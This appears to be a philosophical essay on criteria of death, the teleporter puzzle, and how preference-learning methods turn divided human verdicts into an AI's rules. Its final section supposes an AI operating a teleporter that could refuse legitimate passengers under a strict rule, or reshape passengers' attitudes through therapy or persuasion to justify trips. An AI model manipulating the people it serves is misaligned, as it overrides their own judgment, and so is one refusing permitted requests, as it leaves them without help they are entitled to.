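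Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues distinguish legal pluralism, which lets people choose between rules for declaring death, from ontological pluralism, the view that the question of what death is has several correct answers. Legal pluralism doesn't require ontological pluralism. Someone certain that the motorcyclist is dead might still support New Jersey's exemption, to spare his family or avoid a lawsuit.

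### The attempt to revise the American Act

In 1980 the Uniform Act's drafters saw "no essential disagreement on policy" among the associations that had written earlier model laws. In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts such laws, set up a committee of thirteen lawyers to consider changes, with neurologists and philosophers among the observers. The committee could not agree on a replacement for the Act.

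One problem was the phrase "all functions of the entire brain". A patient whose hypothalamus still controls the body's water balance may pass the accepted tests for brain death without meeting the legal standard. Another problem was the word "irreversible". A heart that doctors could restart, but will not, has stopped permanently but perhaps not irreversibly. What counts as irreversible may also depend on technology. In a Yale experiment described in the Advisory Board's report, researchers restored some functions in the hearts, lungs and brains of pigs that had died an hour earlier.

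The Uniform Law Commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023), a June draft, set out two options. The first kept the old wording. The second replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" and replaced the loss of all brain functions with coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes, all of which doctors can test for at the bedside. In a joint submission, the National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US bishops' conference (NCBC and USCCB 2023) objected that the second option would replace whole brain death with partial brain death. Each side could accuse the other of getting death wrong, because a patient whose hypothalamus still worked might be alive under the first option and dead under the second.

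The committee also discussed a conscience clause, which would have let patients and families reject brain death for philosophical as well as religious reasons. Ludka and colleagues report that the Catholic Medical Association supported it on grounds of religious freedom, and that some secular groups supported it because doctors might misdiagnose brain death. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons and several state hospital associations opposed it.

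The committee's leaders paused the work in September 2023. In an email quoted by Heartland Daily News, they said they still hoped "mid-level principles will become apparent", presumably ones that people with different views of death could all accept. They planned no further meetings but promised to monitor developments. In *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024), Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who led the committee, again described the effort as paused, and it was still paused when Ludka and colleagues published their article in January 2025. NYU Langone reports that the neurologist Ariane Lewis reviewed the positions of 41 organisations after the pause and found that most of the medical ones wanted the law to match medical practice. Until the states change their laws, doctors will keep applying a standard that many of them think is badly worded.

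### What people would choose

The bioethicist Robert Veatch proposed a broader conscience clause in 1976 that would let competent adults choose between the heart-and-lung, whole-brain and higher-brain standards. The whole-brain standard would apply by default, and relatives could sometimes choose for a patient who had left no instructions. Veatch favoured the higher-brain standard but did not expect everyone to accept it.

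*Minds, brains, and hearts* (Neiders and Dranseika, 2020) reports an online survey of 1,416 Latvians that tested whether people's preferences vary this much. Participants read about a patient passing through several stages, from the first symptoms of illness to the decay of his corpse. They chose the stage at which they would want their own death declared, and the stage at which they would want a close relative's death declared. Most chose one of the three standards in Veatch's proposal, but they differed widely over which. They also tended to choose an earlier stage for themselves than for their relatives.

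An earlier study by the same researchers, *In defense of a pluralistic policy on the determination of death* (Dranseika and Neiders, 2018), shows the pattern in more detail. The researchers gave 160 Lithuanians a story about a man with meningitis and described the results as consistent with the Latvian ones.

| When to declare death | Oneself | A close relative |
|---|---|---|
| He is delirious in intensive care | 2.5% | 0% |
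| He has lost consciousness for good but breathes unaided | 30.0% | 13.8% |
| His brain has stopped and a ventilator breathes for him | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| His heart and breathing have stopped | 18.8% | 33.1% |
| His body is cold and stiff a day later | 3.8% | 5.6% |

The three camps match the three concepts in the philosophical literature, but this is weaker evidence for the plural reading than it first appears. The researchers asked when participants would *prefer* a death to be declared "and all medical procedures stopped". A woman who thinks that an unconscious patient is still alive might choose the second stage because she would not want doctors to prolong her life in that condition. The difference between the two columns suggests that some participants reasoned in a similar way, since 34% chose a later stage for the relative than for themselves and 2% chose an earlier one. If they were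 applying a concept of death, they should have chosen the same stage for both, because nobody thinks that relatives die later in the same illness.

Even if the answers did reveal different concepts, it wouldn't follow that the law should let people choose. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* that the study helps to show which options a law should offer *if* people ought to have a choice. Each participant also picked a single stage, so the results show that different people prefer different standards, not that any one person accepts several.

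Surgeons normally follow the "dead donor rule", under which they may remove vital organs only from the dead. Of the 154 Lithuanians who were willing to consider donation in both cases, 14% would let surgeons take their own organs at an earlier stage than the one at which they wanted to be declared dead, and 21% would allow this for a relative who had wanted to donate. If these participants thought that death should be declared when the patient dies, they were accepting an operation that would kill him by their own standard, though they may not have thought of it as killing. Earp and colleagues describe research by Rodríguez-Arias and others in which doctors, medical students and laypeople all tended to say that a doctor had killed a terminal patient if the patient wanted to live, but had let him die if he wanted to die. Whether the doctor acted or merely stopped treatment made much less difference.

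### How much of the split is misunderstanding

Some disagreement about brain death comes from ignorance. Ludka and colleagues cite an earlier American survey in which 28% of the public thought brain-dead people could hear what was going on around them. In their own survey, 1,386 Americans watched a two-minute video about brain death and then answered an average of 4.44 out of five factual questions correctly. Afterwards, 24.4% said they would want treatment to continue if they were brain-dead, and 41.9% thought hospitals should have to continue it for families who reject brain death.

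Despite the video, 12.5% still thought a brain-dead person could wake up. That mistake can explain the choice of at most about half of the people who wanted treatment for themselves. The others may have thought they would still be alive, or may have wanted to give their families time to say goodbye.

Moral views also seem to affect people's judgments. In *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation*, participants read about a surgeon who removes organs from the victim of a car accident. They mostly blamed the death on the accident alone when the story presented the transplant as morally good, but blamed the surgeon too when it presented the transplant as bad. This supports the error reading for at least some verdicts, because the morality of the transplant cannot change whether the patient was already dead. People who disapproved of euthanasia were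 also less likely to agree that the patient was dead before the operation. That result is harder to interpret, since people who think such patients are alive have a reason to disapprove of ending treatment.

### How far the comparison goes

The motorcyclist's doctors and family disagree about when his life ends, but they agree about which man he is, and nobody else has his memories. A legislature can end the practical dispute by choosing a legal time of death. Choosing a time would not settle the teleporter case, because both camps already agree about when the scanner destroyed the traveller's body and when someone woke up on Mars. They would still need to know whether that person is the traveller, who has a house and a wife on Earth.

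A person's view of brain death also doesn't reliably predict their view of the teleporter. Someone who thinks that people last as long as their minds do will probably say that the motorcyclist has died. They will probably also say that the traveller has survived, if they accept any reliable cause of mental continuity. Someone who thinks that people are living organisms may say that the motorcyclist is alive and the traveller is dead. But on Parfit's version of the bodily criterion, which requires a living brain, both men are dead. A patient who breathes unaided but has permanently lost consciousness is closer to the traveller's opposite than the motorcyclist is, because his body has continued without his mind.

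Choosing the wrong standard also has different consequences in the two cases. If the diagnosis is correct, the motorcyclist will never have another experience, whichever standard he chose. A traveller who wrongly accepts the psychological criterion could lose forty years of life by stepping into the cubicle, while one who wrongly rejects it might only have to take a slower ship.

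## Training an AI on split verdicts

A traveller who misjudges the teleporter risks only his own life, but an AI that has learned a ban on killing from human judgments could apply one mistaken verdict to everyone who wants to travel. Developers often teach a model a concept by example. To teach it what counts as killing, they have people called raters read descriptions of acts and label each one as a killing or not, then train the model to match those labels. Nearly all raters would give the same label to poisoning an aunt, but they would disagree about the teleporter, and the developers would have to decide what the model should learn from the conflicting labels.

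The PhilPapers surveys provide realistic numbers for this problem if we treat each philosopher who chose a verdict as a rater. The surveys asked about death, not killing, so we also have to assume that anyone who thinks the traveller dies would say that operating the machine kills him.

### Opposite bans from two surveys

In 2020, 631 philosophers gave the death verdict and 555 the survival verdict, a 53.2% majority of committed answers for death. In 2009, 337 chose survival and 290 chose death, a 53.7% majority for survival. If the majority verdict is used as the label, a model trained on the 2020 answers would learn a ban that forbids operating the teleporter, while a model trained on the 2009 answers would learn one that permits it. Most of this reversal came from a change in which philosophers the organisers approached, so developers could change whether the ban covers the teleporter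 by recruiting raters from different departments. Even within the 2020 group, the majority would have reversed if 39 people had switched from death to survival.

In ordinary killings the victim's body and mind both stop, so examples of them fit a ban based on the bodily criterion and a ban based on the psychological criterion equally well. The teleporter is one of the few examples whose label could determine which ban the model learns. That label may therefore affect how the model classifies cases that no rater has seen, such as replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

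Developers are also unlikely to hire 1,186 raters for each example. Suppose they draw 11 at random from a population divided as the philosophers were in 2020. The chance that at least six of them say "survives" is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.468ᵏ × 0.532¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11,

which is about 0.41. So the panel returns the minority verdict 41% of the time, and a developer who repeated the exercise with a new panel would often get a different ban. Larger panels help slowly. With 101 raters the chance is still about 26%, and it takes roughly 650 to bring it down to 5%. Those 650 raters would only establish which camp was larger.

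Majority voting also discards the size of the majority, so a six-to-five split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), training on combined labels can reward language models equally for a decisive answer whether raters agree or disagree. Majority voting also leaves out the people who declined to choose. If we count them, the death verdict received only 40% of the answers in the 2020 survey, less than a majority.

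### A score near zero

Chatbots often learn from comparisons instead of yes-or-no labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two possible answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, relates the scores u(a) and u(b) of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers a:

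P(a preferred to b) = eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eᵘ⁽ᵇ⁾)

Only the difference between the scores matters. If a share p of raters prefer a, the best-fitting difference is

u(a) − u(b) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This puts "he dies" ahead by 0.13 for the 2020 answers and "he survives" ahead by 0.15 for the 2009 answers. If 99% of raters had agreed, the gap would have been about 4.6.

Raters who didn't care would also produce a gap near zero. If they had to choose between "he dies" and "he perishes", most would presumably pick at random, and the two answers would get almost the same score. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell 1,186 people with firm, opposing convictions from 1,186 people with no preference. The formula suits raters who share the same values and choose less consistently the closer two answers are in quality. For such raters, an even split means that the two answers are about equally good,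 but many people in each camp think the other camp's answer is badly wrong.

A small gap can nevertheless have a large effect on what a chatbot says. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, a number called β controls how closely the chatbot keeps to its original behaviour. If it started out equally likely to give either verdict and training fitted the comparisons perfectly, the odds of its saying "he dies" would be

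(631 / 555)^(1/β).

With β at 1, the chatbot's answer would be "he dies" 53.2% of the time, the same share as among the raters. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, set β to 0.1 when they trained a model on philosophers' survey answers. At that setting, the odds rise to about 3.6 to 1, so the chatbot's answer would be "he dies" 78% of the time. With the 2009 answers, it would be "he survives" 82% of the time. Real training rarely fits the data perfectly, but this calculation shows how a chatbot can become much more one-sided than its raters.

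### Hidden differences between raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effects of hidden context, their term for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data. It might be who the rater is, how she understood the instructions, or a passing mood. In the teleporter case, it could be the criterion of personal identity she accepts. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often, on average, voters prefer them to the alternatives.

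With only two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. Adding a third, such as "there is no fact of the matter", can change the result. Suppose 53 of a hundred raters think the traveller dies and dislike evasive answers, so they rank death first, survival second and "no fact" last. The other 47 rank survival first, "no fact" second and death last. The table shows how often each answer wins.

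| Answer | Against "he dies" | Against "he survives" | Against "no fact" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He dies | – | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| He survives | 47% | – | 100% | 73.5% |
| No fact of the matter | 47% | 0% | – | 23.5% |

The survival verdict now gets the highest score, although 53 of the 100 raters rank the death verdict above it. The developers have changed the model's answer by adding an option that nobody ranked first.

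Raters who chose death could reverse the result by pretending to prefer "no fact" to survival. The average for survival would fall to 47% and that for "no fact" would rise to 50%, leaving death first with 53%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, but a minority badly needs that information. The chatbot learns to leave it out, even though including it would do more good on average. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone, however many there are.

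They also prove a more reassuring theorem, that the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average value if the hidden differences affect each answer's score independently and in the same way. The teleporter case is unlikely to meet this condition, because a rater who accepts the bodily criterion will score "he dies" higher and "he survives" lower, so the effects on the two scores are not independent.

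One proposed method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. Researchers tested it on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful one. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained. In one version of the method, the figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but 0.53 when they combined the two without recording which was which. A figure that low would give a developer reason to suspect that the raters had applied different standards.

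A range of scores can also make a system more cautious. The researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, so an answer scored badly if some raters were likely to object strongly. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another form of the method, scored in this cautious way, did so 13% of the time. It was nearly as good at picking the more helpful answer to harmless questions, at 66% compared with 68%.

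This method could reveal little about the teleporter from a single pair of answers. In the version that describes each range by its average and spread, the chance that a rater prefers "he dies" depends only on the gap between the averages divided by the combined spread. A 53.2% preference therefore fits a gap of 0.08 with a combined spread of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 0.8 with a combined spread of 10. Comparisons with further answers could help distinguish these two cases. But a wide spread would not explain why raters disagree, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count both random mistakes and differences in values as hidden context.

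### Keeping the disagreement

Instead of giving one verdict, a model can predict the distribution of raters' answers, such as 53.2% for death and 46.8% for survival. The prediction's accuracy depends greatly on how the model is asked. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested how well language models could reproduce people's answers to two big surveys of public attitudes, the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. It measured the mismatch between the models' distributions and the real ones, with 0 meaning they were identical. On the General Social Survey, the mismatch was 0.011 to 0.023 when models gave a distribution directly, and 0.056 to 0.090 when their single answers were added up. The difference was larger on the World Values Survey, at about 0.04 compared with 0.23 to 0.38.

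A predicted distribution shows what share of raters hold each view, but not which raters hold it. A developer could know that 47% of raters think people survive the teleporter and that a third think people survive uploading, but not know whether any rater believes both. The PhilPapers organisers had to keep each philosopher's answers linked to see that these verdicts tend to go together.

Keeping every rating sometimes works little better than averaging them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares five ways of handling disagreement among raters when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the paper's scale, and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, which was not clearly different. Taking the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158, picking one rating at random by 0.146, and using only cases on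 which all the raters agreed by 0.039.

This is good evidence that majority voting discards something useful, but it doesn't show that averaging would work for the teleporter. If one rater calls a remark very rude and another calls it harmless, "fairly rude" may be a sensible compromise. But an average of 0.53 between surviving and dying does not mean that the traveller partly died. The researchers could also count lower toxicity as success, whereas the two camps disagree about what would make an answer about the teleporter better. If developers used only cases everyone agreed on, they would leave out the teleporter, and the model would have to extrapolate from ordinary killings.

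Developers can also model each rater separately. The model might learn, for example, that rater 212 tends to follow the bodily criterion, and use that to predict her verdict on a new case. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a system of this kind called jury learning, from Gordon and colleagues (2022), in which the people using the model decide how much weight to give different groups. The system would return the death verdict if most of the jury thought like rater 212, and the survival verdict if most of them disagreed with her. This method preserves the disagreement and requires someone to choose the jury openly.

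Predicting people's answers from the groups they belong to is risky. Shi and Haupt had language models predict real philosophers' answers to the PhilPapers questions from their profiles. Four of the models predicted that philosophers of biology would be more likely than their colleagues to accept the biological view of personal identity, by an average of 43 percentage points. The difference in the researchers' own sample was 11 points, based on fewer than five such specialists, and the full 2020 survey found no significant difference. The predictions seem to rest on the assumption that people who study organisms are more likely to think they are organisms. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) avoids this risk by predicting raters' answers from their previous answers instead of their demographic details. That requires enough answers from each rater, and individuals are hard to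 predict in any case. The language models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* were much better at matching the overall spread of answers than at predicting individual answers.

| Method | Result from the 2020 answers | Result from the 2009 answers | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | He dies | He survives | The size of the majority |
| Single score | Death ahead by 0.13 | Survival ahead by 0.15 | Whether raters are divided or indifferent |
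| Predicted distribution | 53.2% death, 46.8% survival | 46.3% death, 53.7% survival | Which people gave which answer |
| Model of each rater | 631 raters for death, 555 for survival | 290 raters for death, 337 for survival | Nothing in the labels, though they contain no reasons |

### How language models answer philosophers' questions

Shi and Haupt's main experiment suggests that language models tend to understate philosophical disagreement. They had seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate 277 philosophers from their profiles. On the average question, the real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated answers. Part of the gap may come from the method, because they turned off the random variation in the models' answers, and the real philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions. But some models gave every simulated philosopher the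 same answer to questions on which real philosophers differ.

The researchers also used DPO to train a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,434 examples from the 2009 survey. Each example paired a philosopher's actual position with its opposite, so if the philosopher accepted a view, the example trained the model to prefer accepting it to rejecting it. After training, the variation in the simulated philosophers' answers fell by about a third, even though the training data contained real disagreements, and on 15 questions they all gave the same answer. The connections between answers to different questions became more realistic. Shi and Haupt do not know whether the variation fell because of the training method or because there were so few examples, but a fall would be expected if DPO exaggerates small majorities.

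Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a related project in which the philosopher David Freeborn gave various models the 2020 PhilPapers survey. He found that most of them often agreed on questions that divide philosophers, even models marketed by their makers as ideologically different, such as Claude and Grok. He warns against calling these positions beliefs, since a model may be playing a role and may change its answer under pressure. A model's answer to a single question about the teleporter would therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat the case later in the same conversation.

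This matters for developers who use language models as raters to save money. If eleven models all returned the same verdict on the teleporter, a case that divides people evenly would look as uncontroversial as a case of someone poisoning an aunt.

### One set of counts, three explanations

A model that reproduced the human split perfectly would still not have learned what caused it. Raters may have given 631 death verdicts and 555 survival verdicts because nothing settles the matter and they picked whichever word seemed better at the time, because the two groups use "die" for different concepts, or because the traveller survives and 631 raters have overlooked something. A million more labels would make the percentages more precise but would not help a developer tell these explanations apart.

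Training the model on the majority's label would mislead it in all three cases. Depending on the case, the label would present an unsettled question as settled, leave out one of two legitimate concepts, or repeat the majority's mistake. The label would be correct if the traveller dies and the minority is wrong, and the number of people giving each verdict fits that possibility equally well.

Researchers who study language data used to treat most disagreement between raters as error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews work that challenges this view, arguing that raters may also disagree because the wording is ambiguous, they interpret a case differently, or they have different values. This is a useful correction for questions such as whether a joke is offensive. But answers about the teleporter can still be wrong. For example, someone who thinks the machine sends the traveller's own atoms to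 Mars has misunderstood the story.

### What else to ask the raters

The easiest extra data to collect would be second answers from the same raters. If each rater were choosing almost at random, with a 53.2% chance of saying "dies" each time, only about half would give the same answer twice (0.532² + 0.468² ≈ 0.50), whereas nearly all would if they held stable views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends repeated judgments because they can help distinguish ambiguity in the case itself from stable differences between raters or groups and from changes in context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a rater who scores a correct factual explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another, and suggests that in such a case there may be no stable preference to learn.

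Raters would have to answer again some weeks later, preferably about a reworded story, or they might just repeat what they remembered saying. Even then, consistent answers would not show which of the three readings was right, because all three allow for raters who disagree with each other but each stick to their own verdict.

Asking raters how confident they are would at least separate conviction from indifference. A rater who is 55% sure that the traveller dies gives the same label as one who is 99% sure, but a developer might want to treat the two answers differently. If most raters in both camps were nearly certain, the near-zero score would be misleading.

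Raters' reasons are more informative than their labels alone. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, collected people's preferences between answers to contested prompts, along with explicit criteria that help explain those preferences. Scores based on the criteria also predicted how people would rank held-back answers. For the teleporter, one rater might write that a living body has been destroyed, another that a soul cannot travel by radio, and a third that the word "die" was not made for such machines. All three might give the same label, but their reasons suggest different explanations of the split. People can also invent reasons after the fact, so a developer would need to check each rater's reasons against that rater's verdicts on other cases.

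Developers could also use Chalmers's test by rephrasing the question without the word "die". For example, they could ask whether the traveller should expect to wake up on Mars. The answers would help show how much of the disagreement was only about that word.

Finally, developers could record raters' verdicts before and after they read arguments. Half the raters might read the argument that ordinary bodies also replace their matter, then the argument that each of us is an animal, while the other half read them in reverse order. If most people in both camps reached the same verdict regardless of the order, that would be some evidence that the other verdict had rested on a mistake. If they mostly agreed with whichever argument they read last, the experiment would have measured persuasion. This is a real risk, because a description of waking up as the copy changed many people's judgments about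 copies in an earlier experiment. Asking the raters again a month later would show whether the arguments had a lasting effect.

The answers might well support different explanations for different raters. Suppose a fifth of them changed their verdict on learning that the machine on Mars uses new matter, another fifth answered differently a month later, and the rest kept the same verdict throughout. The developers could correct the first group's misunderstanding and record the second group's hesitation, but they would still have to decide what the model should learn from the rest.

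## What an AI bound by a ban on killing should do with a teleporter

An AI that operates a teleporter has to decide what to do when a passenger arrives, however developers handle the conflicting labels. Suppose one passenger is a healthy commuter who can expect to live another forty years and wants to save an hour by teleporting to work instead of taking the train. Another is a patient with a month to live. A hospital on Mars could cure her and give her another forty years, but no spaceship would get her there in time. The machine never malfunctions, so the only doubt is whether people survive teleportation even when it works as designed.

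### Strict and lenient rules

If the vague reading is right, nothing settles whether the AI would kill these passengers by sending them, so it needs a rule for borderline cases. A strict rule forbids any act that counts as killing on at least one sharpening (an acceptable way of making "killing" precise), while a lenient rule forbids only acts that count as killing on all of them. The table applies both rules to three acts, with the bodily and psychological criteria as the only sharpenings.

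| Act | Bodily criterion | Psychological criterion | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting someone dead | Dies | Dies | Forbids | Forbids |
| Teleporting someone | Dies | Survives | Forbids | Allows |
| Erasing all of someone's memories, character and intentions, but leaving the body healthy | Survives | Dies | Forbids | Allows |

The strict rule protects people from having their minds erased, but it makes the AI refuse both passengers. The commuter can catch a train instead, while the patient dies within the month, even though the trip would have saved her on one of the two sharpenings. The rule also becomes more restrictive with every sharpening the developers accept. If they accepted one on which a person survives only while their stream of consciousness is unbroken, the AI could not give anyone a general anaesthetic. They would presumably reject that sharpening,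 because waking from an anaesthetic is clearly survival, but others would be harder to rule out.

The lenient rule lets both passengers travel, but it also lets the AI wipe the mind of a healthy stranger. Developers could prevent this with a separate ban on serious harm, but they would then be relying on that ban, not the ban on killing, in the cases where people disagree about death.

The lenient rule also has a loophole. Suppose the AI teleports a man to Mars and then erases the mind of whoever arrives. On the bodily sharpening, the trip kills the man and the erasure harms somebody else. On the psychological sharpening, he survives the trip and the erasure kills him. Neither act counts as killing him on both sharpenings, so the lenient rule allows each one, yet by the end the AI has killed him on either sharpening. To close the loophole, the AI has to apply the rule to whole courses of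 action, which means keeping track of what it has already done.

J. Robert G. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, mentions ideas that lead to both rules. He points out that a ban on killing innocent people can leave it indeterminate what someone ought to do, because "killing", "innocence" and "personhood" are all vague. One idea is that a ban lapses in borderline cases, which gives the lenient rule. Another is "moral safety", the idea that if it is wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. Extending this from risky acts to borderline ones gives the strict rule.

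Developers might allow or forbid teleporting without noticing. Suppose they tell the AI never to do anything that it would be true to call killing. This instruction allows teleporting if borderline statements are neither true nor false, as some philosophers think, and forbids it if they are both true and false, as others think. Williams illustrates the problem with a bower bird that values blue objects and must decide how to treat borderline blue ones. If truth comes in degrees, the bird can count an object that is 0.6 blue as 0.6 of a blue object. An AI that reasoned this way might count a trip as half a killing, and so consider teleporting two people as bad as shooting one.

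### Choosing when nothing settles the outcome

An AI with neither rule would have to act even though the ban doesn't settle what it should do. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) develops a theory of how to choose in such cases, using an imaginary machine borrowed from Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha enters the machine, a man called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers him an investment that costs about $100 and will bring Omega thousands. On Williams's illustrative scores, investing is worth 100 to Alpha if he is Omega and −100 if he is not. Spending the money on a last party is worth 10 if he is Omega and −90 if he is not.

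If the machine had a 50% chance of killing Alpha, he could average the scores. Investing would average 0 and partying −40, so he should invest. Williams's theory does not allow this averaging when the outcome is indeterminate. Alpha may do whatever is best on at least one sharpening, and he should choose between those options at random, giving each a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. Raising the prize from thousands to millions would not make him more likely to invest.

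Alpha's earlier choices do restrict his later ones. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. Accepting looks sensible if Alpha is not Omega. But if he invests and then cancels, he will end up worse off than if he had never invested, whether or not he is Omega. So once Alpha has acted on the assumption that he will survive, he must keep acting on it. The same requirement would close the loophole in the lenient rule. An AI that had relied on the psychological sharpening to teleport a man could not switch to the bodily one when it wanted to erase his mind.

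Williams's theory also rules out compromises. He imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death, whose doctors can give her an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or nothing. If they merely didn't know whether she was alive, the cheap treatment might reasonably limit the possible waste. But if nothing settles whether she is alive, the cheap treatment isn't best on any sharpening, so they have to choose between the expensive one and nothing. Letting the commuter teleport only once a week would be the same kind of compromise, because he should teleport every day if he survives and never if he doesn't.

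The theory has an alarming result when applied to the commuter's own interests. On one sharpening he saves an hour by teleporting, and on the other he loses forty years of life. If the two sharpenings count equally, the theory implies that he should decide whether to get in by a fair coin toss, because the sizes of the gain and the loss make no difference.

*Prudence and Person-stages* suggests treating indeterminate survival more like a risk. A person could reasonably discount whatever happens after the trip, perhaps by 50%, though the paper leaves the exact rate open. The commuter would then count forty years after the trip as twenty, and take the train. The patient would compare twenty years with one month, and use the teleporter. These are much more sensible answers, but it is harder to say what justifies the discount. A gambler halves the value of a prize because half the time he won't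 get it, whereas here there is no hidden fact about who gets the forty years.

The AI's problem is moral, and Williams's later paper handles the commuter better. It treats an act as permissible if it is not definitely wrong, but adds that a moral agent will choose a clearly permissible option if one is available. If you have promised the bower bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, you should bring the spoon. Similarly, the AI should send the commuter to the station, because delaying him by an hour is not seriously wrong, however the vague concepts are made precise.

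There may be no such option for the patient. If the AI has a duty to save people when it can, refusing to send her is wrong on the psychological sharpening and sending her is wrong on the bodily one. According to Williams, the AI then has to choose arbitrarily. Neutral observers could not condemn its choice, since anyone who accused it of killing her would be taking sides on a question that nothing settles. But he thinks people who choose this way have reason to feel uneasy, because they could just as easily have chosen the opposite.

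The choice would also affect the commuter. On Williams's account, deciding a borderline case commits you to treating such cases the same way in future. Once the AI has sent the patient, it has to treat teleporting as survival and no longer has a reason to refuse the commuter. So whether he can teleport depends on whether a dying patient happened to come first and on what the AI happened to decide. Two copies of the AI might even make opposite choices, so that one sent a man to Mars and the other judged that it could erase the mind of the man who arrived. To prevent this, developers would have to make one choice for all copies.

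*Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, which objects to Williams's theory, denies that rationality includes any requirements that essentially link different times. This gives developers a reason not to assume that a rational AI will stand by its earlier choices, so they may need to write a requirement to do so into its rules.

### Letting each passenger decide

If the plural reading is right, the AI could go by each passenger's own concept of death. If the commuter thinks he would survive, sending him would not be killing him in his sense of the word. The AI should ask a passenger both whether she thinks she would survive and whether she wants to go, because she could answer yes to one and no to the other. The patient might think the trip would kill her but still want a duplicate to bring up her children. By her concept, the AI would be killing her at her request. That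 is close to assisted dying, and a ban with no exception for consent would forbid it. The commuter might be sure he would survive but prefer the train. Sending him against his will would not be killing him, but it would still be wrong.

Children are a harder case because a five-year-old with the patient's illness has no settled view of personal identity, and the AI can't wait for her to form one. Predicting what she would think as an adult will favour sending her whether or not the trip kills her. If the AI sends her, the girl who grows up on Mars will remember Earth and will probably be sure that she survived, and if it doesn't, she will die before she can form an adult view. The AI could ask her parents instead, as doctors do and as happens with brain death under Japan's revised transplant law. If the parents disagree with each other, the plural reading doesn't settle which of them the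 AI should follow. When teleporting would only save a child an hour, the AI can avoid these problems by making her wait until she is older.

Adults can also disagree about whether someone else would survive teleportation. Imagine the patient is unconscious, and her husband says the trip would save her while her sister says it would kill her. If the truth about survival varies with the person judging it, both may be right. If the AI teleports her, it then kills her by her sister's standards, and if it doesn't, it lets her die by her husband's. It seems reasonable to give priority to views the patient expressed earlier, but she may never have thought about teleporters.

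Even an awake, willing passenger cannot consent for everyone the trip affects. The commuter's wife may dread his trip as Jeremy dreaded Mary's in Miller's story, and on the plural reading the AI can't tell her she is mistaken. Most people would probably still let the commuter decide, as they let people climb mountains when their families beg them not to, but his wife's loss counts against the policy.

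The most serious problem is that the AI may be able to change the attitudes it is supposed to follow. In *Prudence and Person-stages*, the teleporter's manufacturer offers Maggie, a frightened customer, a two-week course of therapy guaranteed to make her care about psychological continuity. An AI that could give every passenger such therapy could follow their attitudes perfectly and never have to refuse anyone.

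Asking what Maggie ought to do doesn't help the AI much. Braddon-Mitchell and West give her outlooks before and after the therapy equal weight, and conclude that there is no fact about whether she should avoid it. They also explore a relativist alternative. On that view, Maggie is right by her own standards to avoid the therapy and to save nothing for the woman who steps out of the machine, but that woman is right by hers to complain, so the AI cannot satisfy both.

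A simple safeguard is to go by the attitudes that passengers had before the AI influenced them. This rules out the therapy, but it also makes the AI ignore a passenger's change of mind when its honest answers to her questions caused it. The AI also can't avoid influencing people, since even a description of waking up as a copy can change their verdicts. Developers could have somebody else explain the trip and give the best arguments for both verdicts, and require a few weeks' delay if the passenger can wait that long. They should also not reward the AI for the number of trips it sells.

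### Weighing the risk of death

On the error reading, the trip either kills people or doesn't, and the AI doesn't know which. The split among philosophers is some evidence that it should not be confident either way. Let *p* be the probability that the trip is fatal. If a passenger would live for a time *L* without the trip, and for a time *H* if she takes it and survives, then the trip increases her expected lifetime when

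(1 − *p*) × *H* > *L*.

For the commuter, we can count the hour he saves as an extra hour of life, so *L* is 350,640 hours (forty years) and *H* is 350,641 hours. He should go only if the chance that the trip is fatal is below about 1 in 350,000. For the patient, *L* is one month and *H* is 480 months. She should go unless that chance is above 479 in 480, or about 99.8%.

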